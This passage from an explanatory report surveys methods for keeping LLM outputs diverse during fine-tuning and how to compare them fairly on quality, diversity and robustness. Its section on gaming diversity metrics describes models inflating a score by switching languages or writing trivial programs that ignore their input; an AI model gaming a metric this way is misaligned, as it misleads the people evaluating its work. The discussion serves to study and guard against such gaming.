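All these methods start from models that have already been through SFT, which may have removed much of the variety in their outputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead change SFT itself in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*.

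SFT normally uses the cross-entropy loss, which raises the model's internal score for each token in the example answer and lowers the scores of all other tokens. Suppose a model completing "soak the shirt in" gives detergent a probability of 40%, vinegar 30%, salt 20% and milk 10%. If the example answer is salt, one training step changes the four scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, which lowers the scores of even the good alternatives. Fine-tuning data often have only one answer per prompt, so training keeps moving probability towards that answer.

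Li and colleagues start with two changes to ordinary training. Training lowers the probability of only the currently most likely word, in this case detergent, and it stops once salt has become the most likely word. The full method, GEM, is a smoother version of this. It raises the model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, rescales them, and uses the result to set how much probability each word loses. Suppose salt has reached 70% and the other three words have 10% each. Ordinary training still pushes salt up with a strength of 0.3. With a power of 2, GEM pushes it up with a strength of only 0.06, so training nearly stops while the alternatives still have some probability.

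When examples disagree, GEM trains the model toward a flatter distribution than the one in the data. In this simplified setting, if the answer is detergent in nine out of ten examples and salt in one, ordinary SFT trains the model toward odds of 9 to 1. GEM with a power of 2 trains it toward 3 to 1. The flatter distribution is useful if the examples come from one or two teacher models with strong tendencies, but less so if the tenth example is a mistake.

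Li and colleagues tested GEM on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and report that it performed about as well as ordinary SFT while giving more varied outputs. With repeated sampling, GEM improved Llama-3.1-8B's results by 5 points in chat and 8 points in programming, and it often matched ordinary SFT with half as many samples. These gains matter more than a diversity score would, because GEM's objective directly encourages entropy, which can make outputs varied without making them useful, and success in programming requires useful answers. GEM also reduced the loss of abilities from earlier training by 83%, which is some evidence that it performs better outside the fine-tuning data.

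But later preference tuning could remove much of the benefit. In the earlier example, a reference model gave A nine times as often as B, 60% of people preferred A, and tuning with a beta of 0.1 raised A's share to 99.8%. If GEM had lowered the starting odds to 3 to 1, A's share would still reach 99.4%. GEM makes a real difference only where people have little or no preference between the answers. With no preference, A's share would stay at 90% after ordinary SFT and 75% after GEM. A developer who wants varied answers from the finished model would probably need to change preference tuning too.

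### Asking for several answers at once

Prompting needs the fewest resources, and it also works on models that users can't retrain. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling along with their account of typicality bias. The user asks for several answers and a probability for each, and a program can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. If a model recommends detergent 98% of the time when asked for one method, it has to mention others when asked for five different methods.

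Since the model's weights don't change, its ordinary answers and its win rate stay the same. The method also doesn't train the model on a diversity metric. But it takes more computation and makes replies longer, because the model writes five answers for every one that the program uses. This adds little text for café names but a lot for short stories, which may also get shorter or worse when five have to fit in one reply. The model also writes the probabilities as text, and they may not match how often it would give each answer.

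With verbalized sampling, a model can also repeat the same list instead of the same answer. If every user gets the same five stain removers, users collectively see five methods instead of one, but a metric that compares the items within a single list would overstate this gain. A fair test would collect many lists and compare answers from different lists.

Other prompting methods have had mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* cites two evaluations in which prompts for more diversity often lowered quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested String Seed of Thought, which has the model produce a random string and use it as a source of randomness. The method slightly increased variety on three of four tests but reduced it on NoveltyBench, where quality fell from 4.90 to 0.46, a score low enough to suggest that the model often failed to give a usable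 answer. The share of precise instructions the model followed also fell, from 79.7% to 61.9%. An unusual prompt can disrupt an otherwise reliable model, so it is worth checking whether verbalized sampling causes the same problem.

### Has the trade-off moved?

Darling and SPL both combine quality and variety better than ordinary tuning does. Darling had better quality and more variety than GRPO across temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 on both sizes of Llama, which suggests that raising a GRPO model's temperature can't produce the same combination. SPL likewise did better than DPO at any ordinary temperature, although min-p sampling closed some of the gap.

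Quality and variety can increase together because ordinary tuning removes some variety for almost no benefit. In the earlier example, where two answers have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, giving each answer half the time lowers the average reward by only 0.005. More varied sampling during training can also lead the model to better answers, as may have happened in Darling's maths experiments.

After that, more variety requires worse answers. If the model adds a third answer with a reward of 0.50 and uses all three equally often, its average reward falls to 0.83. SPL at high global temperatures and MoDA with reasoning both seem to have reached this stage. How soon a model reaches it depends on how many good answers a prompt has, so one diversity setting is unlikely to suit every request. MoDA's optional roles and verbalized sampling have an advantage here because a user can ask for variety only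 when it would help.

The evidence would be stronger if human readers had supplied the main quality scores. On open-ended prompts, those scores came from language models or reward models for SPL, Darling and MoDA, and such judges can miss problems like the long explanations for the wallet shops. There is even less evidence on robustness. Of the three, only MoDA clearly compares diversity gains on familiar and very different tasks, and its gain nearly vanished on one of the two new tasks.

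## How can methods be compared fairly on all three criteria?

A fair comparison tests each method at a range of settings and compares how varied the methods' answers are at equal quality. It then repeats the test on kinds of prompts that the training data didn't contain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared four preference-tuning methods on five criteria, including diversity, using both familiar and new prompts. But they tested each method at only one KL weight and two temperatures, so their results can't fully separate the effects of the methods from those of the settings.

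### Why one pair of numbers misleads

Many studies report one quality score and one diversity score for each method, but both scores depend on settings that can be adjusted for any method. Lowering the temperature usually improves quality and reduces diversity. A smaller KL weight (beta) or longer training often does the same, although Kirk and colleagues' results show that changing beta doesn't reliably have this effect. One method can therefore appear to produce more diverse outputs than another only because its developers stopped training earlier or sampled at a higher temperature.

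*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how this can mislead a whole line of research. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a text generator to produce output that a second network can't distinguish from real text. Several research groups had reported that GANs wrote better text than ordinary language models. One test used an artificial source of text with known probabilities and scored each model by how unlikely its output was under that source, so lower was better. Four GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, while an ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1. The same ordinary model scored 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4 and 4.58 near zero, beating every GAN without any new training. But near zero it wrote almost the same sequence every time, and the test didn't measure diversity.

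Diffusion language models, which write text by gradually refining noise, are often scored on how predictable their text is to another language model. A developer can improve this score just by making the text less varied. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) therefore also compares models at the same level of entropy, a measure of how varied the text is.

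### Curves and the Pareto frontier

Caccia and colleagues proposed the temperature sweep as a remedy. The researcher samples from each model at several temperatures, measures quality and diversity each time, and plots the results as a curve. Here is an invented example with two methods:

| Temperature | Method 1, win rate | Method 1, diversity | Method 2, win rate | Method 2, diversity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
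| 0.6 | 64% | 0.18 | 72% | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.30 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 0.36 | 60% | 0.38 |

At a temperature of 1, neither method is better on both measures, because Method 1 is more varied and Method 2 has the higher win rate. Raising Method 2's temperature to 1.4 brings its win rate to 60%, the same as Method 1's, and its diversity is then 0.38, compared with 0.30 for Method 1. Method 2 also has the higher win rate when both methods have a diversity of 0.30, at about 65% (by linear interpolation between its two nearest settings) compared with 60% for Method 1.

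One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of settings that no other setting dominates. In the example, it contains all three settings of Method 2 and none of Method 1, so there is no reason to use Method 1 if you care only about these two criteria. If Method 1 could reach a diversity of 0.45 at a win rate of 48%, and Method 2 couldn't match that, the curves would cross. Method 1 would then be the better choice for someone who needs very diverse outputs.

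*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) gives a theoretical reason for using temperature. Suppose that an answer's quality is its log-probability under the model, ln *P*(*y*), and that the answers must have a fixed entropy. The distribution *Q* with the highest average quality is then

$$Q(y)\propto P(y)^{1/\tau}$$

for some temperature τ. This is Slocum and colleagues' global temperature, which ordinary temperature only approximates. Probability is also a poor stand-in for quality. In the same study, human raters consistently preferred top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*, to ordinary temperature sampling. An evaluator should therefore try more than one sampling rule. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) does this by sweeping each rule's own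 setting in small steps.

Temperature is the easiest setting to vary because it needs only new samples. Saved checkpoints can show the effect of training length with little extra computation, but each new KL weight needs another training run. The settings also interact, so a method's real frontier consists of the best results across all combinations of them. For example, a model trained with a weak KL penalty and sampled at a high temperature might do better than one trained with a strong penalty and sampled at a low temperature.

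An evaluator can add robustness to the comparison by choosing each method's settings on familiar prompts and then keeping them for new ones, as Kirk and colleagues did. In the example, the evaluator would run Method 1 at a temperature of 1 and Method 2 at 1.4, because both then win 60% of comparisons on familiar prompts. If Method 1 won 50% on new prompts and Method 2 only 42%, Method 2 would be more varied but less robust, which results on familiar prompts alone would not show.

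### The judge, the baseline and the prompts

The effect of a judge's error is less obvious in a matched comparison than in a win rate. Suppose a judge overrates long answers and Method 2 writes long ones. An evaluator who raises Method 2's temperature until its win rate falls to 60% will raise it too far, and will credit the method with extra variety that came at the expense of quality. Checking the judge against human ratings at each matched setting is more useful than computing one overall agreement rate, since the judge's errors may grow as the answers become stranger.

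Each possible baseline answers a different question:

- **A base model** shows how much variety the whole tuning process removed, but much of that variety may be worthless. When Shypula and colleagues varied the temperature of three Llama 3.1 models, the base model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran.
- **An SFT model** isolates the effect of preference tuning, but a method that starts from a narrow SFT model will seem harmless.
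- **Human writers** show whether a model is narrow by an outside standard. But ten answers from ten people contain differences between people as well as the variety within each person's ideas, and one person asked ten times might repeat themselves too. Researchers also have to make sure that the people didn't use a chatbot.

Measuring diversity only on familiar prompts can overstate what a method has learned, as MoDA's results on ideas for scientific papers showed. But diversity on new prompts also depends on how much variety those prompts allow. A summary has to follow its source, so any model's summaries will probably vary less than its stories. A change in one model's diversity between two sets of prompts is therefore weak evidence of how robust it is. Comparing several methods on the same new prompts is more informative, as is expressing each method's diversity as a share of the SFT model's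 on those prompts.

### One number or several?

A single score makes it easy to rank methods, but the ranking can depend on how the score combines the criteria. *Control the Temperature* (2025) plots accuracy against diversity among correct answers and summarises each curve by the area under it. In the invented example, the area between each method's lowest and highest measured win rates is 4.26 for Method 1 and 3.34 for Method 2. Method 1's area is larger, even though Method 2 dominates every one of Method 1's settings, because Method 1's curve covers a wider range, including win rates as low as 50%. Areas are comparable only over a shared range, and between 60% and 64%, where both curves have values, Method 2's area is larger, at 1.39 to 0.96.

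Averaging scores across the criteria can mislead because they have different scales. If win rates vary by 30 points between methods and embedding distances by 0.05, an equal average will mostly rank methods by win rate. Rescaling the scores solves this, but the ranking then depends on which methods are in the comparison.

Effective semantic diversity combines the criteria more meaningfully, because it doesn't count unusable answers. In Shypula and colleagues' temperature tests, the score was lower when the temperature was too low, which produced repeated programs, or too high, which produced broken ones. The score can therefore help a developer choose a temperature. Someone who wants one excellent answer would still need a separate quality score, because an answer that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one.

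A merged score makes most sense when the evaluator knows how people will use the model and can set the weights to match. For a general comparison, separate scores and the full curves are more useful, because the right amount of variety depends on the task. Including robustness in the merged score is especially risky, because a model that is good on familiar prompts but dangerous on new ones could get the same average as a model that is fairly good on both.

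### How a diversity metric can be gamed

Researchers use a diversity metric because it usually rises when answers differ in ways readers value. Once training rewards the metric, a model can also raise it through differences they don't value, as Darling's maths model did by switching languages. Synonyms raise a score based on *n*-grams, a change of subject raises embedding distance, and contradictions raise NLI diversity.

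Adding a quality threshold helps only if the threshold is demanding. A model trained on Shypula and colleagues' lenient test for programs could write one function that always returns 1, another that always returns 2, and so on. All 32 programs would be valid and no two would have the same outputs, so the model would get a perfect score even though its programs ignore their input. The original study's models had not been trained on the score, so this is not a criticism of that study.

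Evaluators can also inflate a metric by accident. If they try many checkpoints and temperatures and report only the highest diversity score, they will overstate the gain, because part of it is luck. They can avoid this by choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

The best protection against gaming is to train with one measure and test with a different kind. A second embedding model isn't different enough, since drifting off the subject would probably increase the distances between answers under both models. Tests that reward only useful variety, such as finding a correct proof within many attempts, are harder to game. Where no such test exists, people can read whole sets of answers to the same prompt, which would quickly show whether a model's variety comes from changing language or subject.

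### Four methods on five criteria

Janiak and colleagues extended Kirk and colleagues' design to more methods and criteria in a study presented at a student research workshop of the 2026 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL). They used PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO to train separate models from an AlpacaFarm SFT version of LLaMA 7B, on a mixture of general and safety preferences. They also tested best-of-16 sampling with the reward model used for PPO.

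The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, compared each answer with a reference answer and counted ties as successes. It judged these criteria:

- Factuality is whether the answer is correct and complete.
- Conciseness is whether it avoids unnecessary length and detail.
- Proactivity is whether a refusal of a harmful request also explains the danger or offers a safe alternative.
- Safety combines harmful content, acceptance of harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

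Diversity was measured by applying automatic metrics to 16 sampled answers per prompt. The new general prompts came from AlpacaEval, Sequential Instructions and a set of Reddit posts to summarise. The new harmful prompts came from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor.

The table gives some of the results at a temperature of 1. Each cell shows the score on familiar prompts, then the score on new prompts. The new prompts are from BeaverTails for proactivity and safety, and from AlpacaEval for the rest. All columns except embedding distance are percentages.

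| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Safety | Embedding distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 74 → 61 | 61 → 49 | 54 → 10 | 86 → 60 | 0.26 → 0.29 |
| Best-of-16 | 76 → 63 | 51 → 34 | 75 → 20 | 94 → 69 | not reported |
| PPO | 78 → 59 | 62 → 56 | 67 → 46 | 96 → 86 | 0.26 → 0.30 |
| DPO | 77 → 66 | 43 → 26 | 94 → 63 | 97 → 92 | 0.25 → 0.26 |
| KTO | 80 → 67 | 40 → 32 | 86 → 37 | 98 → 80 | 0.22 → 0.20 |
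| ORPO | 78 → 62 | 62 → 44 | 73 → 23 | 93 → 71 | 0.26 → 0.31 |

No method was best at everything. DPO and KTO did best on factuality with new general instructions but were the least concise on familiar ones. Since the factuality criterion includes completeness, their longer answers may have raised their factuality scores. Janiak and colleagues judge that PPO gave the best balance of conciseness and proactivity.

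The safety results are the strongest argument for testing on new prompts. On familiar prompts, the four preference-tuned models scored between 93% and 98%, and KTO scored highest. But on the new prompts in DataAdvisor, the KTO model complied with 34% of harmful requests and the ORPO model with 46%, compared with about 2% for PPO and DPO.

Temperature affected diversity far more than the choice of method did. On familiar prompts, the overall diversity scores of all the trained models lay between 0.459 and 0.485 at a temperature of 1, and between 0.135 and 0.162 at 0.1. Factuality was almost the same at both settings, although answers were usually less concise at the higher one. Accuracy may start to fall at temperatures above 1, which the study didn't test.

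The overall diversity score also hides a difference between methods. Janiak and colleagues describe it as the average of three metrics, but their published figures match the average of only two, embedding distance and EAD. On AlpacaEval, KTO's embedding distance was about a third lower than SFT's (0.195 against 0.288), while its EAD was higher (0.805 against 0.764). Because these differences partly cancel, KTO's average was only about 5% lower, despite its large loss of variety in meaning. They also conclude that every method except ORPO reduced embedding distance, but PPO's was slightly higher than SFT's on two of the four sets of prompts.

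### How far to trust the comparison

To validate the judge, three expert annotators assessed four models' answers to 160 prompts, giving 1,920 judgments. The judge agreed with them 98.4% of the time on whether an answer accepted a harmful request, 84.8% on proactivity, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. However, the four models were larger systems such as Mixtral 8×7B, and one was the judge itself, Llama-3.1-70B, so the check doesn't show how well the judge assesses a tuned LLaMA 7B. Llama-3.1-70B also wrote the first drafts of the reference answers for the new harmful prompts, which people then corrected.

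Disagreement between judges is a further reason to doubt the conciseness results. Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agreed on conciseness only 35% to 65% of the time, depending on the pair of judges and the model. They agreed on safety at least 97% of the time.

Each method had one KL weight or equivalent setting, such as 0.4 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, and these values aren't comparable across methods. The researchers adjusted PPO's value to prevent false refusals but don't mention doing the same for the other methods. With other settings, KTO might have been safer or DPO more concise. The confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for differences between training runs.

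The training data also differed. The preference-tuned models were trained on safety examples and the SFT model was not, so the safety gains over SFT can't be credited to the methods alone. Karouzos and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work on diversity.

Janiak and colleagues repeated part of the study with Qwen2 and say that the trade-offs were consistent, but the safety ranking of DPO and KTO reversed. On BeaverTails, the Qwen2 model trained with DPO accepted 42% of harmful requests and the one trained with KTO accepted 17%. With LLaMA 7B, the figures were 11% for DPO and 29% for KTO. The study is good evidence that familiar prompts can hide large differences in safety, but it only weakly supports conclusions about which method is safest.

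### Do developers report diversity?

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, alignment, model welfare and performance on dozens of benchmarks. Neither its summary nor its detailed table of contents mentions output diversity or creative writing, though a diversity score could still appear in a section with another title. The closest finding in the summary, which concerns model welfare, is that the model's ratings of its own sentiment were highly consistent across repeated interviews.

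OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports no diversity measure in its safety overview or its opening sections on safe answers, images, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Those sections are unlikely places for one, so this is weaker evidence about the whole card. OpenAI does use a Pareto comparison for the trade-off between handling harmful requests safely and helping with legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improves on earlier models in both respects. A developer could plot diversity against quality in the same way.

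Outside researchers may find it hard to draw such curves themselves. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technical blog, reports that Anthropic tells developers who use Claude Fable 5.2, one of its newer models, to leave out the temperature and top-p settings. Researchers could still vary the prompt and collect repeated answers, but they would have no temperature curve to compare with another model's.
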